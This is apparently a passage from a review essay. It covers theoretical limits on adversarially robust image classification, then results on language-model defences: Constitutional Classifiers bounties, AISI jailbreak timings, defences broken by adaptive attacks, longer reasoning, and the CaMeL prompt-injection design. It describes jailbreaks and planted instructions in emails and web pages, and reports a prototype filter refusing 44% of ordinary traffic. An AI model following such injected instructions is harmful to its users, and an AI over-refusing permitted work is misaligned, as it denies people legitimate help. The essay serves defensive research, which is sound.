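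2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. There is enough data, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

If the field lacked only the right algorithm, better research might have found it sooner. Any of the other reasons would excuse at least some of the slow progress.

### Whether a robust classifier exists

People recognise a photograph despite the changes that fool networks, which suggests that robust classification is possible. In 2018, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi published a proof that seems to suggest the opposite. It applies to a program that draws a long list of numbers from a bell curve and turns the list into a picture. However a classifier divides these lists into two equally common classes, at least 95% of the lists in each class are within a distance of 2 of the other class. This distance is small for long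 lists because a list of 10,000 numbers, treated as a vector, has a typical length of 100. A change of about 2% is therefore usually enough to switch the label.

A small change to the list may still change the picture a lot if the program magnifies it strongly. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that the magnification is very large for realistic photographs, in which case the proof rules out little. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) objected in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the proof also applies to human vision, so it can't explain why networks fail on images that people recognize easily.

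### Training data

Schmidt and colleagues thought that datasets might simply be too small. Their main example has two classes of inputs, each input a list of $d$ numbers. With a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, an input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed list that the learner doesn't know, $z$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets how strong the noise is. A typical entry of $\theta$ has size 1, and $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in a big problem the noise drowns the signal in any single entry.

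One labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with 99% accuracy. The learner flips the example's sign if its label is $-1$ and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. When the classifier multiplies each coordinate of a new input by its weight and sums the products, the signal adds up to about $d$ while the noise mostly cancels.

As in the fast gradient sign method, an attacker can move every entry by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. The weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the loss is about $\epsilon\sigma d$, which can easily exceed the signal. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The signal then survives once $n$ reaches the order of $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or

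$$n \sim \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method does much better. Ignoring constants, any classifier trained on fewer than $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples is wrong on about half of the attacked inputs, however much computing power is used to train it. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but this figure doesn't predict how much data real photographs require, because the constants are unknown and photographs don't come from two Gaussian distributions.

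How many extra training examples robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. In their other case, every entry is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with its class slightly more often than chance. One training example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. If the classifier first rounds each entry to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, it erases every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well. Linear classifiers without the rounding step still need many more.

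MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried the same method on them by adding a fixed rounding layer to the network. The network then needed far fewer training images and almost matched the best known robustness at a perturbation limit of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference. This probably explains much of the early success on MNIST, and why it didn't carry over to photographs.

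On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On unaltered test images, it scored about 87%. The network could therefore classify the images it had trained on robustly but not new ones, as one would expect if it had too little training data. They also used a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, large enough to show where the gains from adding images stop. Ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

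Later progress fits this explanation fairly well, since the 2024 record holder trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images. But its developers forecast that accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited data.

Bubeck and colleagues doubted that data was the main obstacle. If a list of $N$ candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can test every candidate on attacked examples and keep the best, and the number of examples it needs grows only with $\log N$. In the Gaussian example there are essentially $2^d$ candidates, so roughly $d$ examples are enough, but testing all the candidates takes too long.

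### A 2026 result on data

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robustness increases the number of examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor, which seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues outright. Hanneke and Shaeiri worked in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") setting, where a learner needs enough examples to get, with high probability, an error rate close to that of the best rule in some class of rules, whatever distribution the data comes from.

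The size of the class enters through its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, a learner can get its error under attack below $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of examples of order

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

Ordinary learning needs the same order of examples. Earlier bounds for robust learning could be exponentially larger. (A concurrent paper had reached the same result for perfectly robust rules slightly earlier, using a different technique.)

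The two results are compatible because one is about a particular distribution and the other is about the worst possible one. The linear classifiers in the Gaussian example have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the worst-case guarantee requires about $d$ examples with or without an attacker. On the Gaussian data, ordinary learning needs only one example, and robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$, which is still far below $d$.

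Hanneke and Shaeiri's method also differs from what the field does. The formal counterpart of adversarial training is to pick the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on attacked training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail, and that for some very simple classes, every learner that must choose a rule from the class fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri get around this by drawing many random subsets of the data, keeping each example with probability one half. For each subset they find the rule with the fewest errors on attacked examples, and then they combine the rules by vote.

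Nobody could run the exact version on a real network. With 50 training examples there are over a quadrillion subsets, and for each one the learner must find an exact solution to the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues could only approximate. Sampling subsets at random would reduce their number, but the learner would still need an exact solution for each. The guarantee also gives no useful bound for CIFAR-10, because a modern network's VC dimension is far larger than the number of training photographs. Still, Hanneke and Shaeiri hope others can turn the voting idea into a better form of adversarial training.

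### Accuracy

More data wouldn't help if robustness and accuracy were in conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple case in which they are.

Suppose that the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and that one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Guessing the label from the sign of one weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

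Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. This is tiny compared with the noise in each feature, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to $-0.03$, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A shift of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from $+1$ into $-1$, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack, but it can't score higher.

Could some cleverer combination of the features get both? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. Call the labels cat and dog. After the attack, a cat's weak features look exactly like a dog's. If its strong feature still indicates a cat, the attacked cat is indistinguishable from one of the 5% of ordinary dogs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets nearly all ordinary dogs right has to call that input a dog, and so it misclassifies the cat. In general, if the strong feature is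 right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

Even unlimited data wouldn't remove the conflict between standard and robust accuracy, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier on this problem gives over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives 95% on both. Adversarial training works as it should in this example, since no classifier can reach 99% on both measures.

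The obvious objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use fragile features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when training removes them. Ilyas and colleagues later found evidence of such features in photographs.

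Their experiments fit the idea too. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then lowered accuracy.

We can't tell from any of this how large the unavoidable loss is for photographs. It must be smaller than the early results suggested, because more data and larger networks have since closed most of the gap in clean accuracy between robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and the ordinary classifier on the leaderboard. The best ordinary classifier is still almost six points ahead, and some of that difference may be unavoidable.

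### Computation

Bubeck and colleagues favoured a computational explanation. They constructed a task that is easy to learn with a simple linear rule if robustness is not required. A learner with unlimited time could also learn it robustly from a moderate number of examples, but they proved that no efficient algorithm of a very common type can do so, even for small perturbations.

The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include most known learning methods, such as gradient descent. Bubeck and colleagues took Gaussian noise and planted two well-separated groups of points in a few randomly chosen directions. They shaped the groups so that many of their averages match those of the noise. The number of averages such an algorithm needs to find the groups grows exponentially with the dimension, even if each average is extremely precise.

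Bubeck and colleagues believed that methods outside this type also fail, but they couldn't prove it. Nobody has shown that photographs resemble the distributions they constructed, which is a bigger gap. Tramèr (2021) calls such distributions "unnatural" in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The theorem establishes that computation could be the obstacle, which is all that Bubeck and colleagues claimed for it.

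Attackers have limited computing power too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a learning problem whose classifier has adversarial examples, but an attacker with realistic computing power has much less chance of finding them than one with unlimited power. Cryptography protects messages in a similar way. Image classifiers currently lack this protection, since a hundred gradient steps were enough to make a classifier label the cat as guacamole.

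### Model size

A network might also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how smoothly a network can fit its training data. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of distance in the input, so a low constant means that small changes to an image have little effect. For a network with $w$ weights that fits $n$ noisy examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise should allow, they proved that the constant is at least of order

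$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{w}}.$$

A network with about $n$ weights can fit $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, but only with a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{d}$. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$ weights.

The proof is a counting argument. For the kinds of data that Bubeck and Sellke considered, a fixed smooth function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so the chance that it matches $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $w$ weights can produce roughly $e^w$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if $w$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging that gives the law.

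Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, and warned that the comparison was "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but digits don't vary freely in 784 directions, so they used an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then requires 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion weights, while networks trained to be robust at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network.

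Size is at best a necessary condition for robustness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million even if every number counts toward $d$. The Livermore team's record-holding network of 2024 has about 366 million weights, but its robust accuracy is still well below that of people. However, that network trained on many more images than the original 50,000, and counting them all would raise the required size.

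The law also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions stay near their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that about $n$ weights may be enough. For arbitrary data, the minimum Lipschitz constant is only known to be of order $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so hardly a constraint.

Bubeck and Sellke's law describes how a network fits its training data, while robust accuracy concerns new images. They called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes a start on it by proving that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy training data too closely must have a larger error on attacked new data than on attacked training data. For all functions of a given smoothness taken together, the minimum remained of order $n^{1/d}$.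 It changed with the size of the attack only for functions with small errors. These results advance the theory but don't yet give a target for the size of a network.

### Detection

Many researchers turned to detecting altered images because they expected it to be easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr proved that detection is nearly as hard if computing time is ignored.

Suppose that someone has a detector that works against changes of size up to $\epsilon$. It accepts and correctly labels the original image, and for any altered version within $\epsilon$ it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr turns this into a classifier that never rejects anything:

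1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

This classifier is robust to changes of size up to $\epsilon/2$. If the attacker has moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search will find something, because the original lies within range. Anything it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the altered image and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

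The search in step 2 is infeasible in practice for a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to judge claims about detectors. If a detector really has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% at 4/255 must exist and could be learned from the same data. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier at 4/255 reached about 79% without extra training data. He checked the claims made for 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and many of the detectors had already failed retests.

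This check assumes that slow classifiers aren't much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr argued that nobody knew how to gain robustness by using more computing time, and that the evidence suggested data was the limit. If Bubeck and colleagues are right that computation is the obstacle, a very robust classifier that is too slow to use might well exist, and a good detector would be less surprising. Tramèr himself noted that proofs of computational hardness for classifiers don't carry over to detectors.

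### Geometry

Salvatore and colleagues approached the problem by measuring real networks. Their explanation, that a network puts far too wide a range of images into each class, depends on how one measures the range. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of a set of images along its $j$-th main direction. The ratio is 1 if the images vary along a single line. For CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction.

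The participation ratio is about 3,060 for an ordinary network's class regions and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A different method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring images, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The "10 to 20" for photographs therefore combines results from two measures. On ImageNet, the participation ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

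A simple model shows why a wide region might make a network fragile. Salvatore and colleagues placed an ellipsoid at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions and calculated its average squared distance from a random point. The average is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions, roughly the same as between two random points. It drops to about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions, so a much smaller change to the point is enough to reach the ellipsoid.

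Among the 18 leaderboard networks tested, the more robust ones had narrower class regions, and random images were further from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a dimension of about 250. None of the developers had tried to reduce the dimension, so training for that doesn't explain the pattern.

The correlation doesn't establish that wide class regions cause the fragility. Adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and narrow the regions as a side effect. A direct test would be to train networks specifically to have narrow regions and see whether their robust accuracy rises.

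The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, so the resulting images are still almost pure noise. A million samples of pure noise would have a measured dimension of about 3,063. A measured dimension of 3,060 may therefore mean little more than that the network is easy to fool, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their distance measurements starting from photographs and found a similar pattern, but that check didn't cover the dimension.

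### What the results excuse

By the end of 2018, researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect robust classification to need more data than ordinary classification and to reduce accuracy somewhat. Bubeck and Sellke added a reason to expect it to need larger networks. The best CIFAR-10 scores have since risen with larger networks and far more training images. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, using a network of that time and 50,000 training images. Therefore, neither that score nor the slow improvement that followed was a sign of poor work.

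But none of these theorems proves that robust image classification is impossible. The Gaussian problem becomes easy with enough training examples. The conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on there being no strong feature that is perfectly reliable, and the computational barrier depends on a task designed to produce it. Human vision is also evidence that better classifiers can exist. The theory makes the fourth explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that the right algorithm hasn't been found yet, less necessary but doesn't rule it out.

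The difficulty of the problem also doesn't explain why so many papers reported robustness that wasn't there. Difficulty keeps true scores low, but it doesn't make a developer's attack raise a model's accuracy to 100%, or lead anyone to accept a chart in which a classifier recognises plain grey squares. If anything, evidence that the problem is hard should have made reviewers more suspicious of high scores. From 2021 on, they could check a detector's claim simply by halving the claimed distance and looking up the best known classifier at that distance.

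## How language-model defences have fared under attack

Much of the research on adversarial attacks has moved from image classifiers to language models, which people attack in two main ways. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes.

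### Why text looked easier to defend

In 2023, researchers had some reason to expect that text would be easier to defend than images. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) described early experiments in which automated attacks on text mostly failed, though a much better attack soon followed. They also cited a comparison by Jain and colleagues suggesting that filtering out suspicious inputs might work for text.

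Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so the attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps. Carlini was asked after his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* whether this made him more optimistic, and he agreed that it might make defence a lot easier. He said an image can consist of a million continuous numbers, while a text might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possibilities.

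The size of the input space is a weaker argument than it sounds, because an attacker has more inputs to choose from in text than in the standard game on CIFAR-10. A thousand choices, each from 100,000 possibilities, give $10^{5000}$ texts. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can set each of 3,072 numbers to at most 17 values, which gives about $10^{3780}$ images. Attackers on text can also usually change as much of it as they like. The real obstacle is the lack of a usable gradient, which hinders people who test defences as much as it hinders attackers.

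Carlini knew how to test an image defence, but he didn't think anyone knew how to test one for a language model. Defending language models might be easier than defending image models, but researchers still might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

Rando and colleagues explain why defences are harder to test on language models than on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Some judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat. Human experts still find better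 attacks than automated methods do, so there is no equivalent of AutoAttack to run on every new defence.

Rando and colleagues also consider an argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" when a picture shows guacamole. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, which makes a ban on it hard to define and test.

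### Old mistakes in new tests

Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2023 that research on language-model defences might repeat the faulty evaluations of earlier work on image models. Their example was a defence with a certified guarantee, published a month after the attack it was meant to stop. They bypassed it by relaxing one assumption about the attacker.

Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and broke all of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of its members, Carlini and Tramèr, had taken part in the image retests and had long argued that developers test their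 defences too gently.

By this measure, language-model defences are faring as image defences did. But Nasr and colleagues say they were testing whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. A defence that took a week to break instead of a minute would still have failed their test. Most of the evidence of improvement comes from studies that measure how much effort an attack takes.

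### Classifiers around the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to stop only universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. The researchers reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional leak would be much less dangerous.

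Their defence adds two language models to the one it protects. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is being written and can stop it. To train them, the team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype defence. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

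A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it lowered the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic generated these attempts itself, and an average over prepared attacks is poor evidence of what a determined person could find.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model protected in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The model held for five days, but over the next two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.

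Anthropic points out that the participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, though in practice it could have updated them in response to the attacks.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why imperfect protection could still matter. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a dangerous process has $N$ steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting good instructions for each, the chance of getting good instructions for all of them is

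$$0.6^N,$$

or about 0.6% for ten steps. (Their own version also allows for partial answers.) The calculation treats the steps as independent, and a universal jailbreak is precisely the case where they aren't, since one discovery unlocks most of the steps together.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found ways around the earlier classifiers. These attacks tended to make the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind reduced a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

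The team compared the earlier design with three new ones, again by paying outsiders to attack them. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
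|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version avoids most of the computation by reusing calculations the protected model has already done. A linear probe, essentially a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, monitors every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

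Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of the four systems, but a single vulnerability is very little to base a comparison on. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four. If the attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

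The two-stage system in the third row gives another reason for caution. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version's clean record comes from about a third as many attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But they measured the earlier design's rate at 0.073%, so the new rate is about a third lower. The reduction in computation is much larger, and measuring it doesn't depend on counting rare events. It matters because a company is more likely to leave a defence running on all its traffic if the defence needs almost no extra computation.

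### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks companies' models with their cooperation. It has no model to sell, so its results are a useful check on the developers' own. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

It also reported that these had become harder to find in some cases. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

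Those figures come from only two systems. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies called expert time "a pretty rough metric". But he said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to break.

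Protection varies by type of request and by company. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time needed to jailbreak recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can cheaply remove its training to refuse and switch off any classifiers around it, and the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded.

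AISI attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into particular defences. It found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Topics with few innocent uses may also be easier to protect, because a filter can be strict without annoying many people.

Anyone with the weights and a standard program could attack most undefended image classifiers in seconds. Hours of expert work are a real improvement on that, especially as AISI expects a novice to need far longer. But the seven hours were spent finding the jailbreak, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it in minutes until the company notices and responds. How much protection the extra hours provide therefore depends on how quickly the company reacts, which AISI's figures don't measure.

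Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, accept that newer models may well be harder to attack, but argue that this is average-case progress and that worst-case robustness has barely improved. This is compatible with their colleagues' results, because a worst-case guarantee requires that no attack exists, and AISI has found one every time. Davies expected attackers to keep improving too, and thought that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

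### Giving the model more time to reason

Classifiers protect only the topics that their developers choose. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a more general defence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They tested two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason through a problem before answering. They varied how much computation the model used for reasoning and how much effort the attacker made.

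In some of the tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate fell, in many cases to nearly zero, though in a few settings it rose at first.

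The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve their ordinary answers. If the result holds more widely, language-model developers may therefore avoid the loss of accuracy that troubled image researchers for years.

More reasoning helped much less reliably when attackers asked for harmful content. The rules for such requests left room for interpretation, even people often disagreed about whether an answer broke them, and attackers found loopholes that extra reasoning didn't close. Zaremba and colleagues compared the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more accurately with more time but still needs someone to write it.

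A success rate near zero also falls short of worst-case robustness. The study measured particular attacks with limited budgets, such as at most 25 attempts in one set of mathematical tests. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes about 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues reproduced the robustness gain from longer reasoning in smaller models with public weights. They also found that longer reasoning made the models less robust if the intermediate reasoning was accessible. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and even light training on attacked data can increase the benefit. Longer reasoning therefore looks more like an addition to adversarial training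 than a replacement for it.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Debenedetti and colleagues took another approach to prompt injection in 2025. Their system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), doesn't try to make a language model resist hidden instructions. It restricts what those instructions can cause. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
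2. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the data that the program needs. It cannot use any tools itself.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before the program uses a tool, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the action.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a confidential report to the address in some meeting notes, and someone has changed the address. Separating the two models prevents the notes from adding new steps to the program, but the quarantined model can still return the wrong address. A policy can use the interpreter's records to block the email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the report.

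The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, in which agents carry out simulated tasks that involve tools and untrusted material. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo and completed tasks at a comparable rate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says it is likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Debenedetti had also led the team that built AgentDojo, so CaMeL's developers knew the test well.

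CaMeL's result depends less than most on which attacks the test includes, because its interpreter applies the same checks whatever the untrusted text contains. A filter has to recognise an attack, and a new attack may look different from the old ones. Like a certified defence for images, CaMeL can rule out certain failures altogether, provided that the interpreter works correctly and someone has written the right policies.

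CaMeL's protection is as narrow as its policies. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no defence against a user who wants to jailbreak the model. It also works best when the privileged model can plan the task in advance, which is difficult if the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requires. False information can still get through as data. For example, text planted in a product review can make the quarantined model summarise the review wrongly, and the assistant can then pass the false summary to the user without breaking any rule.

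## What each side says language-model safety research should learn

CaMeL limits what hidden instructions can do instead of making a language model resist them. Researchers disagree about whether others should redefine their problems in a similar way because they disagree about what went wrong with image classifiers. Some want researchers to start from a real attacker. Others want them to avoid any problem that includes the old problem of adversarial examples. Others recommend smaller problems that anyone can measure. People who think the new defences are already working want to keep improving them. Some researchers give more than one of these answers, and Carlini has argued both for avoiding the old problem and for measuring smaller ones.

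### Start from an attacker and secure the whole system

Critics of the standard threat model believe image researchers spent years defending against an attacker nobody had encountered in practice. Gilmer and colleagues called a rough outline of a real system and its attacker "the bare minimum" for security research. They also wanted researchers to consider future threats, preferably ones that resemble real situations.

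Apruzzese and colleagues proposed a procedure based on the same complaint. A designer estimates how likely an attack is from what it would cost and what the attacker would gain, then simulates it to measure the damage, and builds a defence only if the risk justifies the expense. Costs should include people's time, which researchers could estimate roughly from how long it took to write the attack's code. On this view, a defence can work by making attacks take more resources or by making failure worse for the attacker, for example through a higher chance of being caught, even if attacks remain possible.

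A company that followed this advice would work on a chatbot's accounts, filters, monitoring and connected tools as well as its model. Companies already do some of this, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. But chatbots lack one protection that Facebook had, because someone attacking a chatbot usually sees the reply at once and can adjust the next attempt.

The procedure works best for attacks that are common enough to count. For a rare catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped to design, there may be no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood, and the aim is to prevent the first one. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, even if companies reasonably deal with more common threats first. They end their paper by acknowledging that real attackers may compute gradients, and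 they ask for better ways to investigate attacks on machine learning to find out whether attackers do this.

### Avoid problems that contain adversarial examples

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, not to choose a goal that is a strict superset of the adversarial examples problem, because "if it is, you're going to lose."

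One problem contains another in this sense if solving the first would also solve the second. Suppose a chatbot must refuse to discuss any picture of a weapon and must discuss every other picture, whoever sends it. To get this right every time, the chatbot would need a classifier that no small change to a picture could fool. A company that promises such a chatbot is therefore also promising to solve the problem of adversarial examples. The task gets easier if the chatbot may refuse some harmless pictures, and a chatbot that refuses all pictures can't be fooled into discussing a weapon.

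Carlini said there were many ways to choose a problem that avoids this trap, but he didn't describe any. CaMeL fits his advice well because its guarantees don't depend on the model reading hostile text correctly.

Carlini expects defeat because image classification should have been an easy case. A five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, and researchers can state the goal in one line. They can also use gradient descent to search for failures automatically. This surprised Carlini as a security researcher, because nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs. People have to look for them one at a time.

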